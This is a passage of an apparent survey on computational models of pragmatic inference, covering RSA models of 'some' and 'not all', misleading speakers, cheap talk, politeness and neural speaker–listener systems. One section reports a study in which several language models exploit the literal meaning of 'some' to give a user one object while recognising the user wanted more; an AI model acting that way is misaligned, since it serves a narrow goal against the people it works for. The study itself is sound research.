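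A second experiment used number words and found a more graded effect. Many linguists think that "one" literally means at least one, and that listeners infer "exactly one" as an implicature. If Laura has looked at two of the three letters and says that one has a check, there are probably not three checks, because she would have seen two of them. There could still be two, because the letter she hasn't opened could contain one. Participants bet significantly more on one check than on three, but not more on one than on two. A theory in which ignorance cancels the implicature entirely would not predict this pattern without further assumptions.

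With alpha at 3.4 and a 62% prior chance that any letter has a check, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets in both experiments at 0.96. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller analysed all the responses using each participant's own estimate of what Laura knew, the correlation was 0.95. Participants were rarely certain whether she knew the exact number. On average, they bet $27 that she did after she looked at one letter, $35 after two and $93 after three, apparently because she might have found out some other way. An artificial listener should likewise assign probabilities to what its partner knows.

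### Which question the speaker is answering

A speaker who knows that all the students passed may still say "some" if that is all the listener needs to know. Suppose a school keeps a grant if at least one student passes. An inspector asks whether the school will keep it, and the head teacher replies, "Yes, some of the students passed." The inspector has no reason to conclude that anyone failed. Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question that the participants are trying to settle.

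In an RSA model, a question sorts the states into groups that give the same answer. The inspector's question puts "some but not all passed" and "all passed" in one group and "none passed" in another. The speaker now tries to convey the right group instead of the exact state:

utility = log L0(group containing the true state | message) − cost

If all the students passed, "some" and "all" both make L0 certain of the right group, so the head uses them equally often, whatever alpha is. After "some", L1 gives "some but not all" a probability of 2/3. If the question were how many passed, the probability would be 17/18 at alpha = 4. L1 also reaches 2/3 when the speaker picks at random among the true messages. If "some but not all" were available as a message at the same cost, the probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and the inspector would learn nothing from "some" about whether anyone failed.

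A listener who does not know the question can infer it together with the state:

L1(state, question | message) ∝ P(state) × P(question) × S1(message | state, question)

Suppose the grant question and "how many passed?" are equally likely, alpha is 4, and the messages are again "none", "some" and "all". After "some", the listener gives "some but not all" a probability of about 0.78. The listener also raises the probability of the grant question from 0.5 to 0.59, because a speaker answering it has more reason to say "some".

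The question also determines which further conclusions are worth drawing. Unger and Buschmeier modelled this using relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's alternative to Grice's maxims. On this theory, an utterance is more relevant the more it improves the listener's picture of the world and the less mental effort it takes. Listeners try interpretations in order of how easily they come to mind and stop at the first that is as relevant as they expected.

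In Unger and Buschmeier's example, Peter offers Mary coffee at six in the evening, and she says that she doesn't want to drink energizing drinks at this time of day. Peter has to supply the premise that coffee is an energizing drink. Their program represents what he wants to know as queries about whether Mary would refuse each of eight drinks, and it scores an interpretation by how much it changes his answers. Under the interpretation they treat as the intended one, the probability that she would refuse rises from 0.40 to 0.92 for coffee and falls from 0.60 to 0.02 for fruit tea. The total change, measured with a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 2.35.

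They then varied the interpretation by adding facts about whether Mary is health-conscious. The score stays at 2.35, so the program selects the smaller interpretation, which should take less effort. If Peter also wants to know whether she is health-conscious, perhaps because he will be serving food later, adding the same facts raises the score to 2.42 and the program selects the larger interpretation. Only Peter's question differs between the two cases.

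Unger and Buschmeier leave out the literal listener. They argue that listeners work out the explicit meaning of a sentence, such as what "this time of day" refers to, in parallel with its implications, so there is no separate stage of literal interpretation. This objection is somewhat persuasive for ordinary conversation, but less so for reference games, where each message is true in a fixed set of states.

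Their alternative is at an early stage. They wrote the candidate interpretations and chose the probabilities by hand, did not test the results on people, and modelled only the listener. The score also counts any change of belief, so fruit tea contributes 1.46 of the 2.35 and coffee only 0.19, although Peter had asked about coffee. An interpretation that answered only the coffee query got an infinite score. The procedure avoids choosing it only because it first discards interpretations that leave queries unanswered.

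### What else the speaker could have said

The exam game had no message for "some but not all", and the complexity requirement on scales also excludes it as an alternative to "some". Without such a rule, a listener who hears "some" could rule out "all" and conclude "not all", or rule out "some but not all" and conclude "all". Linguists call this the symmetry problem.

The problem also appears in RSA. With equal priors, equal costs and alpha at 1, a speaker who knows that all passed still says "some" 1/3 of the time. When "some but not all" is an available alternative, a speaker who knows that some but not all passed also says "some" 1/3 of the time, and "some but not all" the other 2/3. "Some" is then equally likely in both states, so L1 still assigns each state a probability of 1/2 and the implicature disappears.

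*On the characterization of alternatives* (Fox and Katzir, 2011) develops an earlier proposal by Katzir and solves the problem by restricting the list of alternatives. The listener forms alternatives by replacing parts of the sentence with other words, or with phrases already in the sentence or conversation. Replacing "some" with "all" gives an alternative, but "some but not all" does not count because it needs extra structure. Linglib's *Fox & Katzir 2011*, a formalisation for a computer proof checker, verifies this example for the grammatical theory of implicature. The silent "only" has no effect when both alternatives are on the list, but it yields "not all" when the list contains just "all".

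Fox and Katzir also argue that context cannot make only one of the two alternatives relevant, because anyone who cares whether some of the students passed, and whether all did, also cares whether some but not all did.

The restriction allows too many implicatures. Feinmann (2025), in *On breaking symmetry by complexity*, points out that "murdered" is no more complex than "killed", yet "Julia killed Jane" doesn't implicate that Julia did not murder her. Asking about murder explicitly doesn't produce the implicature either. "Has Julia eaten all of the cookies?" "No, she ate some" is a natural exchange, but "Has Julia murdered Jane?" "No, she killed her" is odd. The restriction also excludes some implicatures that people draw. According to Breheny, Klinedinst and colleagues (2018), in *The Symmetry Problem*, it handles "some" and "all" but misses some inferences from "not all" to "some", and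 some that depend on the particular occasion. Swanson, in *Structurally Defined Alternatives and Lexicalizations of XOR*, doubts that any single factor governs every implicature of quantity.

Schwarz and Wagner (2026), in *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives*, restrict the strengthened meaning instead of the list of alternatives. A listener may not strengthen a sentence to a meaning that an equally simple sentence already expresses without an implicature. "Some" therefore can't be strengthened to "all", because "all" expresses that meaning just as simply. It can be strengthened to "some but not all", because stating that meaning outright takes more words. They also reject the claim that context can never break the tie. *Revisiting the role of structural complexity in symmetry breaking* reaches a similar conclusion about special cases, but proposes that ties usually go to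 the alternative most similar in structure to the original sentence.

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, keep both alternatives on the list and make the longer one more costly. In the calculation above, if "some but not all" costs log 4 (about 1.4) more than the other messages, a speaker who knows that some but not all passed says "some" 2/3 of the time. A speaker who knows that all passed says "some" 1/3 of the time, so L1 gives "some but not all" a probability of 2/3. At alpha = 4, the same cost raises that probability to 16/17. No rule has to exclude any sentence, because speakers rarely use the high-cost ones and the listener gives them little weight.

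However, the strength of the inference now depends on message costs that the theory doesn't specify. Bergen and colleagues assume only that longer messages have higher costs. Feinmann's example is a problem here too, because "murdered" has about the same cost as "killed", while "unintentionally killed" is longer and so has a higher cost. Other things being equal, the model therefore predicts the missing implicature.

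The cost-based answer has a different limit for artificial agents, because their messages are often single symbols with the same cost. If the speaker has a symbol for "some but not all", the listener is right to infer nothing further from "some". If the listener wrongly assumes the speaker has that symbol, it misses a real implicature. The opposite mistake, wrongly assuming that the speaker has a symbol for "all", is worse because the listener may then conclude "not all" with near certainty when "some" fits both states equally well.

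In most of this work a researcher writes the list of alternatives. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, use language models to generate it. In their framework, SAGE, a "proposer" generates possible utterances or interpretations and an "evaluator" judges them, for example for truth or complexity. Ordinary code carries out the steps of a pragmatic theory.

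One of their tests used 15 stories with pairs of sentences like "Black Bart killed the sheriff" and "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The longer sentence suggests that something about the killing was unusual. For each possible situation, the language model proposed three ways a speaker would normally describe it. If one of these was simpler than the sentence the listener had heard, the program ruled out that situation. It then chose the more likely of the remaining situations. It picked the expected interpretation about 80% of the time for both kinds of sentence. When asked directly, the same language model was almost always right about the short sentences, but it almost always chose the ordinary situation for the long ones too.

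A broader test compared SAGE with 285 people, who each read two short conversations and chose what the speaker meant from four options. It also used an existing set of 20 conversations with human answers. In this version of SAGE, the language model checked which of Grice's maxims the speaker seemed to have broken, then proposed interpretations that would explain why. Averaged over three language models, SAGE was more accurate than asking the model directly and better predicted the spread of human answers. The gain came from the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. With GPT-4o, the fit to human answers was about the same either way.

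The maxims contributed less than this design suggests. A version that only proposed interpretations, without checking any maxims, also did better than the direct question. The evaluator marked nearly every maxim as broken, far more often than people did. In the sheriff test, people rated the proposed sentences as natural as the researchers' own sentences for the same situation. Language models can therefore suggest plausible alternatives, but the models tested found it harder to judge them by theoretical criteria. All of those models are well behind current ones.

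### What the words mean to the speaker

Even a complete list of messages is of little use if the listener is wrong about what they mean to the speaker. Bergen and colleagues handle this with lexical uncertainty. The listener considers several lexicons, works out what a speaker using each one would say, and averages the results:

L1(state | message) ∝ P(state) × the sum, over lexicons, of P(lexicon) × S1(message | state, lexicon)

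Each lexicon may narrow the ordinary meaning of a message but not widen it. The speaker can also stay silent, at a high cost, so that there is always something to do when no message is true. For the students, leaving out the state in which none passed, "all" has only one possible meaning and "some" has three. Let the lexicons be equally likely and alpha be 1:

| What "some" means | S1 says "some" if some but not all passed | S1 says "some" if all passed |
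|---|---|---|
| Some, possibly all | 1 | 1/3 |
| Some but not all | 1 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 2/3 | 5/18 |

L1 therefore gives "some but not all" a probability of 12/17, or about 0.71, slightly less than the 3/4 it gives when it is sure of the ordinary meaning. This listener can also learn about its partner. Suppose it later finds out that all the students passed. That rules out the second lexicon and leaves the first and third with probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5. If the listener carries these probabilities over to the next class, it will give "some but not all" a probability of only 0.48 when it hears "some". A listener with a fixed lexicon would draw the same inference as before.

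Lexical uncertainty also explains why listeners interpret some messages differently even though they have the same meaning in a fixed lexicon, such as "I started the car" and "I got the car to start". Suppose an ordinary start is twice as likely as a troublesome one, the longer sentence's extra length lowers its utility by one unit, and alpha is 4. In one possible lexicon, the longer sentence means only that there was trouble, while the shorter one fits both situations. A speaker who had trouble then uses the longer sentence about 60% of the time, because L0 would assign trouble a probability of only 1/3 after hearing the shorter one.

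In the opposite lexicon, the longer sentence means only an ordinary start. A speaker whose car started normally uses it 8% of the time, since the shorter sentence takes less effort and already gives L0 a 2/3 probability of the right answer. When the listener averages over all the lexicons, it associates the longer sentence with trouble, and further rounds of reasoning strengthen the association.

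The same mechanism lets a listener infer what a speaker knows from their choice of words. "Some or all of the students passed" has the same literal meaning as "some of the students passed", but it suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether all of them did. Because "some" might be taken to mean "some but not all", a speaker who doesn't know has a reason to use the longer phrase, which leaves both possibilities open, while a speaker who knows that some but not all passed uses the shorter one.

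In this model, the candidate meanings can only be narrower than the ordinary one, so it cannot represent a speaker whose "some" also covers "none". This limits its use for agents whose messages have drifted from ordinary English during training.

To decide whether "some" conveys "not all", an agent needs to represent at least the following about its partner:

- which states the partner's observations leave open
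- which question the partner is answering
- which messages the partner could have sent, and what each would have cost
- which states each message is true of in the partner's lexicon
- how reliably the partner picks the best message, how many rounds of reasoning it goes through, and whether it wants the listener to reach the right answer

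## What changes when speaker and listener want different things

The inference from "some" to "not all" depends on what the speaker wants as well as on what the words mean. Suppose a school gets money for extra lessons if an inspector believes that some of its students failed. The head teacher knows the results and won't say anything false. The head says "some passed" if only some of the students passed, because "all passed" would be false, and also if all of them passed, because "all passed" would lose the money. An inspector who knows about the money should conclude from "some passed" only that at least one student passed.

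### The exam game with a misleading speaker

As before, the three states are equally likely, and a truthful speaker always says "some" when some but not all passed. Let s be the probability that the speaker says "some" when all passed. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears "some" should give "some but not all" a probability of

1 / (1 + s)

A cooperative speaker with alpha at 1 has s = 1/3, so L1 believes "some but not all" with probability 3/4. The head who wants the money has s = 1, which makes the correct probability 1/2, the same as the literal listener L0's. A trusting L1 who meets this head still believes "some but not all" with probability 3/4.

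An inspector who is unsure of the head's motives can average over them. If the head is cooperative with probability c, then

- s = c × 1/3 + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − 2c/3
- belief in "some but not all" = 1 / (2 − 2c/3) = 3 / (6 − 2c)

With c at 1/2, the belief is 0.6.

The more rational a listener expects the speaker to be, the larger its error when it misjudges the speaker's motive. At alpha = 4, a trusting L1 believes "some but not all" with probability 17/18, while the correct probability for the misleading head is still 1/2. Doubt about motives also limits the strength of the inference. If the inspector thinks the head is cooperative with probability c, the inspector's belief in "some but not all" can be at most 1 / (2 − c), even if cooperative speakers always say "all" when it is true. This limit is 2/3 when c is 1/2, and c would have to be about 0.94 for it to reach 17/18.

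The inspector can also learn about the head's motives. If she starts with c at 1/2, hears "some", and later finds out that all the students passed, c falls to 1/4, because a misleading head is three times as likely to say "some" when all of them have passed. The next time she hears "some" from the same head, her belief in "some but not all" should be about 0.55.

### Speakers who want the listener to believe "all"

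Conflict can also strengthen the implicature. Suppose the school instead gets a bonus if all its students passed, and the head still cannot lie. If all passed, the head says "all" to collect the bonus, so when the head says "some", the inspector can be certain that not all passed. The inference is stronger than with a cooperative speaker at alpha = 1, who sometimes says "some" when all passed.

| Speaker | Says "some" if all passed | Correct belief in "some but not all" after "some" |
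|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Wants "not all" believed | 1 | 1/2 |
| Equally likely to be cooperative or to want "not all" believed | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Wants "all" believed | 0 | 1 |
| Equally likely to be cooperative or to want "all" believed | 1/6 | 6/7 |

Economists made a general version of this argument about sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on the label, a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If the seller writes nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that the seller's disclosure allows, so the seller does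 best to disclose everything.

The buyer gets from "at least six" to "exactly six" as a Gricean listener would, by comparing what the seller said with what the seller could have said. But the buyer doesn't need to assume that the seller is helpful. The seller's wish for a higher price replaces Grice's maxim of quantity, and the ban on lying replaces the maxim of quality.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport them. The salesman never chooses a report that sells less than the full truth would, so the buyer's estimate of quality after the report is always at least as high as it would be with all the data. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot overestimate quality on average. The two estimates must therefore always be equal, so the salesman's reports hide nothing that matters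 to the buyer.

This proof assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, as Milgrom pointed out. In the exam game, the inspector must know that the head has seen all the results. Suppose that half the time, the head who wants the bonus knows only that at least one student passed. The head then has to say "some" even when all passed, so s rises from 0 to 1/2 and the inspector's belief in "some but not all" falls from 1 to 2/3.

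### How much survives when speakers can lie

The disclosure argument fails if the head can lie without consequences. A head who wants the bonus would then say "all" in every state, and the inspector would learn nothing. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of direct communication into two groups, those that follow Grossman and Milgrom and those that follow Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

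Sobel and Crawford studied a better-informed sender whose interests may partly differ from the receiver's. They showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true value. If the players settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar.

A standard example shows why the ranges appear. A student's mark is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The listener wants an accurate estimate, and the teacher wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. Each loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the one they want. The teacher can't credibly report exact marks, because a teacher who expected to be believed would add 10. But the teacher can credibly say whether the mark is below or above 30, and the listener then estimates 15 or 65.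 If the mark is exactly 30, the teacher wants an estimate of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so the teacher prefers to say "below" for lower marks and "above" for higher ones.

If the teacher wants the estimate to be only one point too high, the teacher's messages can distinguish up to seven ranges. If the teacher wants it to be 25 or more points too high, the messages can't credibly convey anything. A listener who can't check the speaker's claims should therefore ask how far their interests diverge, because messages are vaguer but still useful when the divergence is small.

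### Whether a misleading implicature commits the speaker

Most game-theoretic work on pragmatics assumes that speaker and listener share a goal. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) notes that the framework doesn't require this, because cooperation depends on the players' payoffs, and applies the idea to courtroom dialogue. The best-known example in Asher and Lascarides's *Strategic Conversation* (2013) is also courtroom dialogue. A prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a Swiss account himself, although he had.

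Asher and Lascarides use the case against Grice. On their reading, a Gricean listener can infer "no" from the reply only by assuming that the speaker has adopted the questioner's goal of finding out the answer. The prosecutor believed that Bronston had had an account, so he could not assume that Bronston shared this goal. The implicature should then disappear, and the reply should be as uninformative as "I'm six feet tall". Yet the prosecutor and most others took it as a negative answer.

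They conclude that the implicature comes from a norm of coherent conversation, under which listeners normally take a reply to a question as an answer if it can be one. They distinguish this from whether to believe the answer and from whether the implicature is "safe", meaning the speaker cannot plausibly deny having committed to it. Bronston could say he never claimed to have had no account. Had he said "Only my company had an account", he could not have denied it, because "only" has to exclude someone and the question makes Bronston the obvious candidate. A court convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, ruling that the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question.

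Asher and Lascarides' game-theoretic model explains why the prosecutor's reading was reasonable but unsafe. The prosecutor gains 2 by recording an answer from a straightforward witness, loses 2 by recording one from a witness who is misdirecting him, and gets 0 if he treats the reply as no answer. If p is the probability of misdirection, recording an answer is worth 2 − 4p on average, which is more than 0 when p is below 1/2. They argue that p is usually low, because witnesses want to look cooperative in front of a jury. But the prosecutor overlooked that Bronston could have said "no", as he had to the previous question, and should have asked why he didn't.

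A Gricean could reply that the listener need only assume that the speaker is presenting himself as cooperative. Asher and Lascarides answer that recognising this already depends on the norm of coherence. Whichever side is right, a listener needs to distinguish what a speaker is conveying from what is probably true. In the exam game, a listener can calculate what the speaker is conveying by treating him as cooperative, and what is probably true by using a realistic value of c. An inspector who does both need not believe "not all" to hold the head responsible for suggesting it.

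### Politeness

Politeness creates a milder conflict, since the speaker may care more about sparing the listener's feelings than informing them. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students to imagine that a poetry club had discussed their poem in their absence. In one version, a member then told them that "some people loved your poem", and in the other that "some people hated your poem". When asked whether it was possible that everyone had, 83% said no after "loved" but only 58% after "hated". Fourteen students ruled out "everyone" after "loved" but not after "hated", and one did the reverse.

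The difference could instead arise because someone who learns that some people hated a poem may not care whether everyone did, just as the inspector in the earlier grant example did not care how many students passed. A second experiment, with 120 students, tested this by varying whose chili or group trip the remark was about. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely a speaker was to say "some" if all six people had loved or hated it. When it was the listener's own, the averages were 4.1 for "loved" and 5.6 for "hated". When it was a restaurant's chili or someone else's trip, they were 3.9 and 4.3, which did not differ significantly. This supports politeness as the explanation, though the difference between the two gaps was only just significant.

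Participants in a third experiment seemed to recognise the trade-off. They gave "some" an average of 7.3 out of 10 for kindness when the speaker knew that all six people had hated something, but only 3.0 for accuracy and honesty across the loved and hated cases. So people partly blame a speaker for a misleading "some", even when they approve of the motive.

The exam calculation predicts the same asymmetry. A speaker who wants to please will say "everyone" if everyone loved the poem, like the head who wants the bonus, but "some" if everyone hated it, like the head who wants money for extra lessons. With an even chance that the speaker is just being informative, the probability that everyone did is 1/7 after "some loved" and 2/5 after "some hated". The experiments report how many people think "everyone" is possible, not how probable they think it is, so only the direction of the difference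 can be compared.

Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, found an effect in the same direction with larger samples. In their first study, 45% of participants thought it possible that everyone had hated their speech, compared with 32% when the word was "loved". In the second, the speaker had talked to everyone in the audience, and the figures were 45% and 12.5%. Making the speaker knowledgeable strengthened the inference to "not all" only for the pleasant remark, as one would expect if listeners suspected her of holding back bad news.

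Mazzarella and colleagues think that Bonnefon and colleagues misdescribed the effect. On their account, listeners do understand "some hated your speech" as conveying "not all", but are less inclined to believe it. Asher and Lascarides draw the same distinction. To test their account, Mazzarella and colleagues timed how long participants took to read the remark and, separately, to answer the question. Reading times did not differ between "hated" and "loved", but answers took longer after "hated". They had also predicted that "yes" answers would be slower than "no" answers only after "hated". That pattern did not reach significance in either study, so the timing data fit their account but do not establish it.

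### Listeners who exploit the literal meaning

A listener can also have a reason to interpret "some" uncooperatively, for example when a speaker asks it to give something up. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, put 14 language models in this position. The prompt told the model that it controlled a robotic system and owned a number of objects, such as gold rings. It had to keep as many as possible but give objects when requested. A user then said "give me some of your" objects, and the model had to say how many it would give. One ring satisfies the literal meaning, although the user almost certainly wants more.

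The experiment used four kinds of object and four starting amounts, from 10 to 10,000, and ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Llama-3.1-70B gave one object in 318 of the 480 trials, or 66%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave one, even when it had 10,000. Most of the other models gave more as their supply grew, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than one but hardly varied the number. Raising the price of the objects had no consistent effect on how many any model gave.

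To check whether the models understood the request, the researchers asked them separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14 models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose "more than one" every time. Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so 87.5% of the time, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version did so 34% of the time. The two models that most often gave one object therefore knew how people ordinarily use "some". However, the separate question left out the instruction to keep as many objects as possible, so the answers show that the models could identify what the user wanted, but not that they did so while deciding how many to give. In one explanation that the researchers reproduce, Llama-3.1-70B noted that "some" is ambiguous and chose the smallest quantity to keep as many pencils as possible.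 The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The experiment shows that some models, when given the goal of keeping objects, will pursue it as far as a request literally allows, at the expense of what the user evidently wants. It does not directly test "not all". The models exploited the gap between "at least one" and "more than one", and nobody asked whether the user would have been happy with all the rings. The models also had no interests of their own in any obvious sense, because their goal came from the prompt.

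This tendency varied with the kind of ambiguity. In a card game with rules of the form "A and B or C", the models could get a better outcome by choosing how to group the conditions. A score of 50 meant that a model did not exploit the ambiguity, and 100 meant that it always took the better outcome. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been more generous with "some", scored highest at 69.8, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 59.7. Llama-3.1-70B scored 51.4, which was not significantly different from 50. The newest of these models dates from February 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

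A user who suspects that an agent has a competing goal can protect himself by asking for five rings instead of "some". He gives up the brevity of implicature because he can no longer rely on the agent to infer what he leaves unsaid.

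## Building recursive reasoning into learned speakers and listeners

In the examples so far, a researcher wrote down the states, the messages and the lexicon, and the recursion ran over those lists. A neural network that has learned to describe pictures has no such lists. It can produce any sentence, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode what it has learned about meaning. Researchers have added recursion to such networks either at run time, when a trained agent chooses a message or an interpretation, or during training, so that the weights adapt to the reasoning that uses them.

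### Proposing messages and scoring them

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, built a speaker for a reference game with two cartoon scenes. In one game, the target scene showed an owl wearing a hat and sitting in a tree. "The owl is wearing a hat" and "the owl is sitting in the tree" were both true of the target, but only the second distinguished it from the other scene.

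Their data were 10,020 scenes with up to six captions each. People had written the captions for single scenes, so the data contained no examples of telling two scenes apart. Andreas and Klein trained two networks on them. The literal speaker, S0, learned to produce the captions people write for a scene. The literal listener, L0, learned to match a caption to its scene when a randomly chosen scene was the alternative. To describe a target, the program combines them:

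1. S0 proposes a number of descriptions by random sampling, ignoring the other scene.
2. L0 estimates, for each description, the probability that a listener would pick the target.
3. The program scores each description as S0(description | target)^lambda × L0(target | description)^(1 − lambda) and sends the one with the highest score.

This is close to the RSA speaker. Taking logarithms and dividing by 1 − lambda turns the score into log L0 minus a cost that rises as S0 becomes less likely to produce the description. Always sending the top-scoring description corresponds to an infinite alpha.

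Lambda matters because L0 is imperfect. A speaker that maximised L0's score alone might find a string of words that makes L0 pick the target but means nothing to a person. A lambda of 0.02 was enough to prevent this, and human raters gave the resulting sentences 4.8 out of 5 for fluency, the same as S0's. Larger values made the captions generic. For one pair of scenes, the caption was "mike is holding the burger" at 0.1 and "the airplane is in the sky" at 0.2.

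In the final test, people who read the program's descriptions picked the right scene 81% of the time, compared with 64% for S0 alone and 69% for an earlier method that trains a captioner to favour distinctive captions. When the scenes differed in only one object, the figures were 68%, 53% and 58%. The program used the same training captions as S0, so these gains came entirely from reasoning at run time.

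*Colors in Context* (2017) reports that most early work of this kind concerned speakers. It explains that listeners are harder because they have to apply Bayes' rule to a model of the speaker, or go one level further and reason about a speaker who reasons about L0. *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021) extended Andreas and Klein's scoring rule to dialogue, where the speaker also chooses which objects to talk about. The partner sees the objects from a different view, so the speaker can only approximate what the partner will understand, but the scoring still helped.

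### Agents with an invented code

Andreas and Klein's networks learned from English captions, while *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (Kang, Wang and de Melo, 2020) tested run-time reasoning on agents that had invented their own code. The speaker and listener saw images of objects in eight colours and five shapes, from different viewpoints. Messages had up to five symbols from an alphabet of 17, and both agents earned a reward when the listener picked the correct object out of two. After a million rounds, the researchers froze the networks and treated what they had learned as the agents' habits.

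The agents succeeded in 90.1% of test rounds. But the code mainly described colour, and in the roughly 200 rounds out of 1,000 where the two objects had the same or similar colours, accuracy was only 53.0%, barely above guessing. Kang and colleagues then added several kinds of reasoning without any further training:

| Reasoning at run time | All rounds | Similar colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 53.0% |
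| Speaker reasons about a literal listener (best version) | 90.6% | 55.6% |
| RSA, two rounds | 90.9% | 54.0% |
| IBR, two rounds | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Equilibrium method | 94.9% | 74.6% |
| Sequential equilibrium method | 98.8% | 94.0% |

Reasoning by the speaker alone helped little, because the literal listener reacted in much the same way to every message the speaker might send about two similar objects. The speaker sometimes found a useful new message, but the listener didn't respond to it.

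RSA and IBR differ because an RSA speaker chooses messages probabilistically, while an IBR speaker always sends the one most likely to be understood. Suppose the objects are A and B, and the literal listener gives A a probability of 52% after message 1 and B a probability of 52% after message 2. In the standard RSA formulas with no penalty on any message, a speaker who means A prefers message 1 by odds of (52/48)^alpha, and the next listener's odds for A after message 1 are the same. Each round therefore raises the odds to the power alpha. With alpha at 1, the listener stays at 52% after any number of rounds. With alpha at 4, it reaches 58% after one round, 78% after two and 99% after three. An IBR speaker sends message 1 for A and message 2 for B, so the listener is certain after one round.

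Kang and colleagues used alpha = 1 for RSA and alpha = infinity for IBR, the two extremes of this range. Their RSA also favoured the speaker's habitual messages, so the calculation above simplifies it, but the failure is consistent with the threshold at alpha = 1 that Zaslavsky and colleagues proved. Strictly false messages prevent this failure in the exam game, but they are missing here because a trained listener rarely rules anything out completely. The 54.0% is therefore good evidence against using alpha = 1 with a vague code, but weak evidence against probabilistic recursion in general.

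IBR still failed in about a fifth of the hard rounds. When a message is not the best choice at an early step of the reasoning, its probability drops to zero, even if it would have been useful later. Kang and colleagues' equilibrium method avoids this by comparing complete codes. A speaker's strategy assigns a message to every object, and a listener's strategy assigns an object to every message. Both players get 0 unless the listener's strategy recovers every object from the speaker's message. Otherwise, each player's payoff is higher the closer its strategy is to its habits. Both agents compute the equilibria of this game and use the one that is best for both.

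Sometimes no equilibrium is best for both players. Suppose one equilibrium uses message 1 for A and message 2 for B, another uses message 1 for A and message 3 for B, and each player prefers a different one. Message 1 means A in both, so the speaker can safely send it for A without knowing which equilibrium the listener has in mind. The sequential method adds a search for messages that stand for the same object in every equilibrium that uses them. This raised accuracy on the hard rounds from 74.6% to 94.0%.

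The drawback was that the speaker chose messages it was less likely to send by habit. In the hard rounds that succeeded, the chosen message had an average probability of 0.36 under the speaker's habits, compared with 0.56 without reasoning. For example, the speaker habitually sent "okccc" for almost all yellow and white objects, but with reasoning it sent "okdcc" for some white ones and "okncc" for some yellow ones on the right. These distinctions had arisen in training, but a listener that relied on habit could not use them.

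The method also assumes that each agent knows the other's habits exactly. Kang and colleagues replaced the exact copies with models that the agents had learned by imitating each other. These models matched the real partners with a similarity of about 97%, but accuracy on the hard rounds fell from 80.6% to 68.6% for IBR and from 94.0% to 69.9% for the sequential method. The sequential method lost most of its advantage over IBR, though Kang and colleagues call both fairly robust. The computation it needs also grows quickly. With two objects and ten messages, a round of RSA or IBR takes on the order of 20 steps, while the equilibrium method takes about 100,000.

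Kang and colleagues also tested the idea in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the units of a team sent each other lists of numbers that encoded what they had observed. The encoding usually changes little between moments, so sender and receiver can both predict it. The sender transmitted only the difference from the expected value, and the receiver added that value back. A message of zeros then means "as expected", much as a speaker's silence can. On a map with three units against four, the team's advantage over the original method grew as more of each message was randomly lost. Kang and colleagues worked out the equilibrium by hand in advance, and the units did no recursive reasoning during the battle, so the result supports relying on shared expectations but does not test RSA or IBR.

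### Near misses and longer conversations

RSA treats every wrong interpretation as equally bad. That is a poor fit for colours, where mistaking one blue for a slightly different blue matters less than mistaking blue for green. Carlsson and Dubhashi (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games*, proposed a variant called structured RSA, in which the speaker gets partial credit for near misses:

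utility = log of the sum, over states, of similarity(state, true state) × L(state | message)

If a word leaves the listener undecided between two colours, ordinary RSA gives it a utility of log 0.5, or −0.69. Structured RSA gives it log 0.95, or −0.05, if the colours have a similarity of 0.9, and log 0.55, or −0.60, if their similarity is 0.1. The speaker therefore tends to use one word for similar colours.

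Carlsson and Dubhashi applied both versions to colour names from 110 languages in the World Color Survey. The speaker has far fewer words than there are chips on the colour chart, so perfect communication is impossible. They compared each result with the most accurate naming system possible at the same complexity, where complexity is the amount of information the words carry about the chips. One or two rounds of structured RSA brought the systems close to this limit. One round of ordinary RSA did not bring them closer, and unlimited rounds moved them further away.

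Conversation adds a different difficulty, because both partners may know things the other doesn't, and what they have already said should affect how they interpret the next message. Most applications of full recursion had covered a single message, as Fried and colleagues noted in their survey. Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, extended it to many turns. At each turn, three calculations follow one another:

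- Each agent estimates the other's private information. For each possibility, it multiplies together the probabilities that a partner with that information would have sent each of the partner's earlier messages.
- The speaker chooses a message by how likely it makes the right answer to the joint task, averaged over what the listener may know, less the cost of the message.
- The listener updates its belief about the answer by asking which private information would have led the speaker to say this.

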